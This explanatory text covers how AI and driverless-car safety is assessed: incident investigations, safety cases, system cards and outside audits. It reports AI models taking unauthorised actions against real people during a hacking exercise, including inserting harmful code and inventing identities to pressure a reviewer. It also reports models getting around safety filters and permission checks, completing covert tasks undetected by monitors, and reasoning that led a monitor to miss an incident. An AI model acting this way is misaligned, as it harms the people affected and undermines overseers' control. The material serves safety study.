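Replays can also test safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real.

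The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise for which the institute deliberately gave models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Of 122 runs with seven models, ten included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to put pressure on the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

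| Model | Runs with unauthorised actions | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

Some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and one run could make misbehaviour in later runs more likely. The true uncertainty for Mythos 5 is therefore larger than the 95% interval of 10% to 36%, which assumes independent runs. The total of 19 unauthorised actions is even less suitable for calculating a rate, since most belonged to one connected series of events. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve legitimately, though UK AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without this mistake.

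In its first report on the incident, the institute could not yet say when the model understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional exercise. UK AISI has since measured attacks of this kind in simulations, and GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Anthropic and UK AISI each investigated incidents in which they were involved, unlike the NTSB in the Uber case. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave the evaluation group METR access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks to allow an outside check. UK AISI also planned a review by METR. Neither arrangement gives METR the NTSB's legal power to demand evidence.

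## Safety cases and outside checks before release

Crash reports, chat logs and incident investigations are available only after people start using a system, so whoever decides whether to release it has to do so without them. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, companies support that decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of driverless cars and language models have adopted the idea.

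### The parts of a safety case

The *claim* in a safety case is a statement of what is safe, where and to what degree. The *evidence* includes test results and field data, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The *assumptions* are things that must be true for the argument to work but that the evidence doesn't establish.

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city and wants to expand to a second, which has trams. Human drivers in the second city have 3 injury crashes per million miles.

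| Part | In this invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the new city, the taxis will have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers |
| Evidence | 12 injury crashes in 20 million miles in the first city, and none in 200,000 miles of test drives on streets with trams |
| Argument | 90% of the driving will be on streets like those in the first city and 10% on streets with trams, and the average of the two upper bounds, weighted by miles, is below 3 per million |
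| Assumptions | Ordinary streets are equally dangerous in both cities, the safety drivers on the test drives prevented no injury crashes, and the software stays the same |

The first city's record gives an upper bound of about 1 injury crash per million miles. For the streets with trams, the rule of three gives 15 per million. The combined bound is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4

The combined bound of 2.4 is below 3, so the claim holds if the assumptions do. But most of the 2.4 comes from the tenth of the driving on streets with trams, which the company knows least about. If trams ran on 20% of the taxis' routes, the bound would be 3.8 and the case would fail. The company could keep its taxis off most of those streets at first, or test there for longer. With 600,000 test miles there and no injury crash, the combined bound would fall to 1.4.

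The arithmetic in a safety case is easier to check than the assumptions. If a safety driver braked just in time to avoid hitting a tram, the test record would show fewer collisions than the car would have had without a driver. To estimate the driverless collision rate, the company would need to simulate what would have happened without each intervention.

### Waymo's readiness process and UL 4600

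According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo makes a new safety decision for every major change, such as new software, a new vehicle or a wider service area. It delays the change if it can't establish that the cars are ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria the company uses.

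For one criterion, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares its software with a model driver who is sober and always watching the danger. For another, it compares the predicted crash rate at each severity level with a human baseline. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity and stops that block the road. Several are process measures, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the known hazards.

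Waymo sets targets before each evaluation. The specialists responsible for each method report on the new version, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can introduce a release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. A cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. For example, if the true rate were 10 injury crashes per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles would limit expected injury crashes to one.

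Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into a single risk figure, which Favarò and colleagues consider unachievable at present, so the final decision relies on expert judgement. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can see how Waymo decides but can't check whether a particular version passed.

Waymo argues in its safety case that following this process consistently will keep unreasonably dangerous cars off the road. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages the case. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and concluded that the programme met an industry consortium's guidance and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such arguments. The audit is useful evidence about process, but the auditors didn't measure how the cars drive.

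UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires companies to write a safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes for them to consider. Companies choose their own targets and have to justify them, since the standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Someone independent of the people who wrote the safety case has to assess it.

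The standard also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold once the cars are on the road. In the tram example, one indicator would be the share of miles on streets with trams. The combined bound reaches 3 when that share is one seventh, so the company should reconsider its case before the share gets that high.

Regulators may also have to approve parts of an expansion. In January 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a wider range of driving conditions (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

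### How crash data test the case

Crash data can contradict a safety case fairly quickly if the company made a numerical prediction. Suppose the taxis in the tram example have three injury crashes in their first million miles. A true rate of 2.4 would produce three or more about 43% of the time, so this result is consistent with the safety case. Seven crashes would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of seven or more would be only about 1%, and the company would have to find out which assumption was wrong.

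Waymo adds monitoring during the first stage of a release to check whether the cars perform as predicted. Its published results show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is strong evidence that its process has produced cars that are safe overall on city streets. But a good average can hide a mistaken assumption about one hazard, such as the construction sites that led to the June 2026 recall. OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the results, but outsiders can't do the same for each Waymo release because Waymo doesn't publish its predictions.

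### A system card read as an argument

With each major model, language model companies usually publish a *system card* that describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Some also publish *risk reports* that cover all their models. These documents contain many parts of a safety case, but the argument can be harder to find among the test results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, to approved users. The card gives different kinds of reasons for its main claims about catastrophic risk.

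| Claim | Main basis | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from known biological and chemical weapons is low | Safeguards | A jailbreak, or filters that are switched off |
| The model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Missing capability | Tests that fail to bring out what the model can do |
| The model can't dramatically speed up AI research | Missing capability | A rise in ability that the tests miss |
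| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Observed behaviour, and limited ability to hide bad behaviour | Different behaviour in situations that Anthropic hasn't observed |

For new weapons, Anthropic relies largely on experts who tried to plan them with the model. They found that it offered few original ideas, showed poor judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Another exercise supports the claim less. Five teams, each with a biologist and a language-model expert, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The exercise was small and didn't involve making a weapon, but the model apparently replaced some specialist knowledge.

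The claim about AI research depends partly on a test called CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored well below that, and slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also gives weight to its staff's daily experience with the model, which is closer to real research but harder for outsiders to check.

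As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had less confidence in its August 2026 assessment of a stronger internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that the model could help someone with basic technical training, and relies on filters, access controls and rapid responses to jailbreaks. It takes a similar approach to hacking. When Fable's filters flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion depends on the filters recognising the request.

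The misalignment claim is based on automated audits and monitoring of the model's work inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of the replies covered, the monitoring found that the model had got around safety filters or permission checks to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Still, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 such cases in a million replies, so the argument also depends on how much damage each could do.

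Anthropic also argues that its models are poor at hiding harmful actions. In one test without written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 completed a covert task undetected 22% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, even though the newer model faced a stronger monitor. With written reasoning, the rates were 13.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 15% for the older model. Anthropic concludes that its oversight is about as hard to undermine as before. But these rates depend on the monitor as well as the model, so Anthropic's claim about its models' limited ability is partly a claim about its safeguards.

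### Which of these claims have met the evidence from use

Anthropic had made similar claims for earlier models, and by September 2026 their use had exposed weaknesses in two of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in the safeguards. Nobody could rely on those filters to protect every conversation, however well they performed in tests, though the gap doesn't mean that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

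In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it kept that rating for Mythos 5.1. It said Claude's break-ins during hacking tests had made the company less certain, although it thought its detailed arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The increase was cautious, but it leaves open which part of the argument was too optimistic.

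In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice dangerous behaviour, but it found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old test runs. Mowshowitz also doubts that ruling out the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic lists would rule out unlisted ones.

Watching how people use a model is a poor way to test whether it can help develop a new weapon, because few people may try and those who do will hide it. The claim about AI research is easier to check because Anthropic can observe its own staff. Anthropic has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, but it warns that its indicators would be slow to show a recent change.

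### Confirmation bias and its remedies

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage their authors to look for evidence that the system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

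One remedy is to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a convincing argument could still be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a search by six reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the safety case Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

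The reviewers found much less support for the first step than for the second. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more, although nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers' other example is weaker, because the software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 fell below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

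The reviewers had to choose a threshold because DeepMind's case didn't define severe harm. It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and whether the model included tools and long-term memory. The reviewers also asked what would make the case out of date, since developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks. They still praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do, which made these gaps visible.

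*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI depart from many of the basic methods of safety engineering. Engineers in older industries usually begin by listing hazards and assessing how likely and severe each one is. If an AI developer begins instead with the tests it already has, its safety case may cover only what those tests can measure.

Companies can also separate the people who write a safety case from those whose work is being defended. Waymo has the case written by certified safety experts who didn't develop the evaluation methods. The methods' owners correct factual errors, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should make the writers more willing to criticise a method, but everyone involved still works for a company that wants to release its cars.

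### Access, independence and the right to publish

Outside reviewers have less stake in the release, but what they can find out depends on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to confidential material such as training records, model internals and staff interviews. Auditors would examine the whole company, because harm can also come from stolen models, internal use or poor decisions by managers.

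The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice and would be the baseline for advanced AI. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

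METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is one example of the access outside evaluators now get. Anthropic let METR test the model for ten working days with the model's reasoning visible, shared scores on 212 benchmarks, and let it interview a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced AI research projects lasting several weeks, but said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company and couldn't establish whether it had used the case in deciding to release Gemini.

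A reviewer's independence also depends on their financial ties and on who chooses them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and AI companies, and rely less on payments from the companies they audit. They also want rules to stop companies from seeking out auditors likely to favour them. Developers can currently have a strong influence on the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

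An outside reviewer's right to publish matters most when the reviewer disagrees with the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey on how useful the models were, but METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, but the published review gave readers less reason to believe it.

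Publication is also a check on later edits. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to update its review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinion.

Companies don't always use outside review when their rules allow for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on choosing external reviewers and their access to information. Yet Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

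Even a thorough audit can soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when they no longer hold, for example after a model update. The International AI Safety Report found that tests before release don't reliably predict later behaviour, which is another reason for auditors to keep checking after release.

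### Do better safety grades mean less harm?

Scorecards reduce many company practices to a grade, so the public can compare companies. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic scored highest, but the index found the industry as a whole unprepared for existential threats (Digital Journal, 2026, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*).

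The grades cover areas such as transparency, governance and safety frameworks, so they mainly measure process. Better practices may well prevent harm, but a company can publish an excellent policy and fail to follow it. The experts also criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between its technology and a deadly strike on a girls' school in Iran. Krishan presents this as contradicting the top grade. But the report doesn't establish what role the technology played, and a single case can't show whether higher grades go with less harm.

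To test that link, researchers would need each company's rate of harm for similar uses. Public incident counts can't provide that rate without data on how much each system is used. Disclosure also biases the comparison, because a company that reports its failures may earn a better transparency grade and also appear to cause more harm. With only nine companies, even a correlation of 0.6 between grades and harm rates could be due to chance. Researchers could learn more by following individual companies over time and checking whether failures per conversation decrease after a company adopts a practice that raises its index grade.
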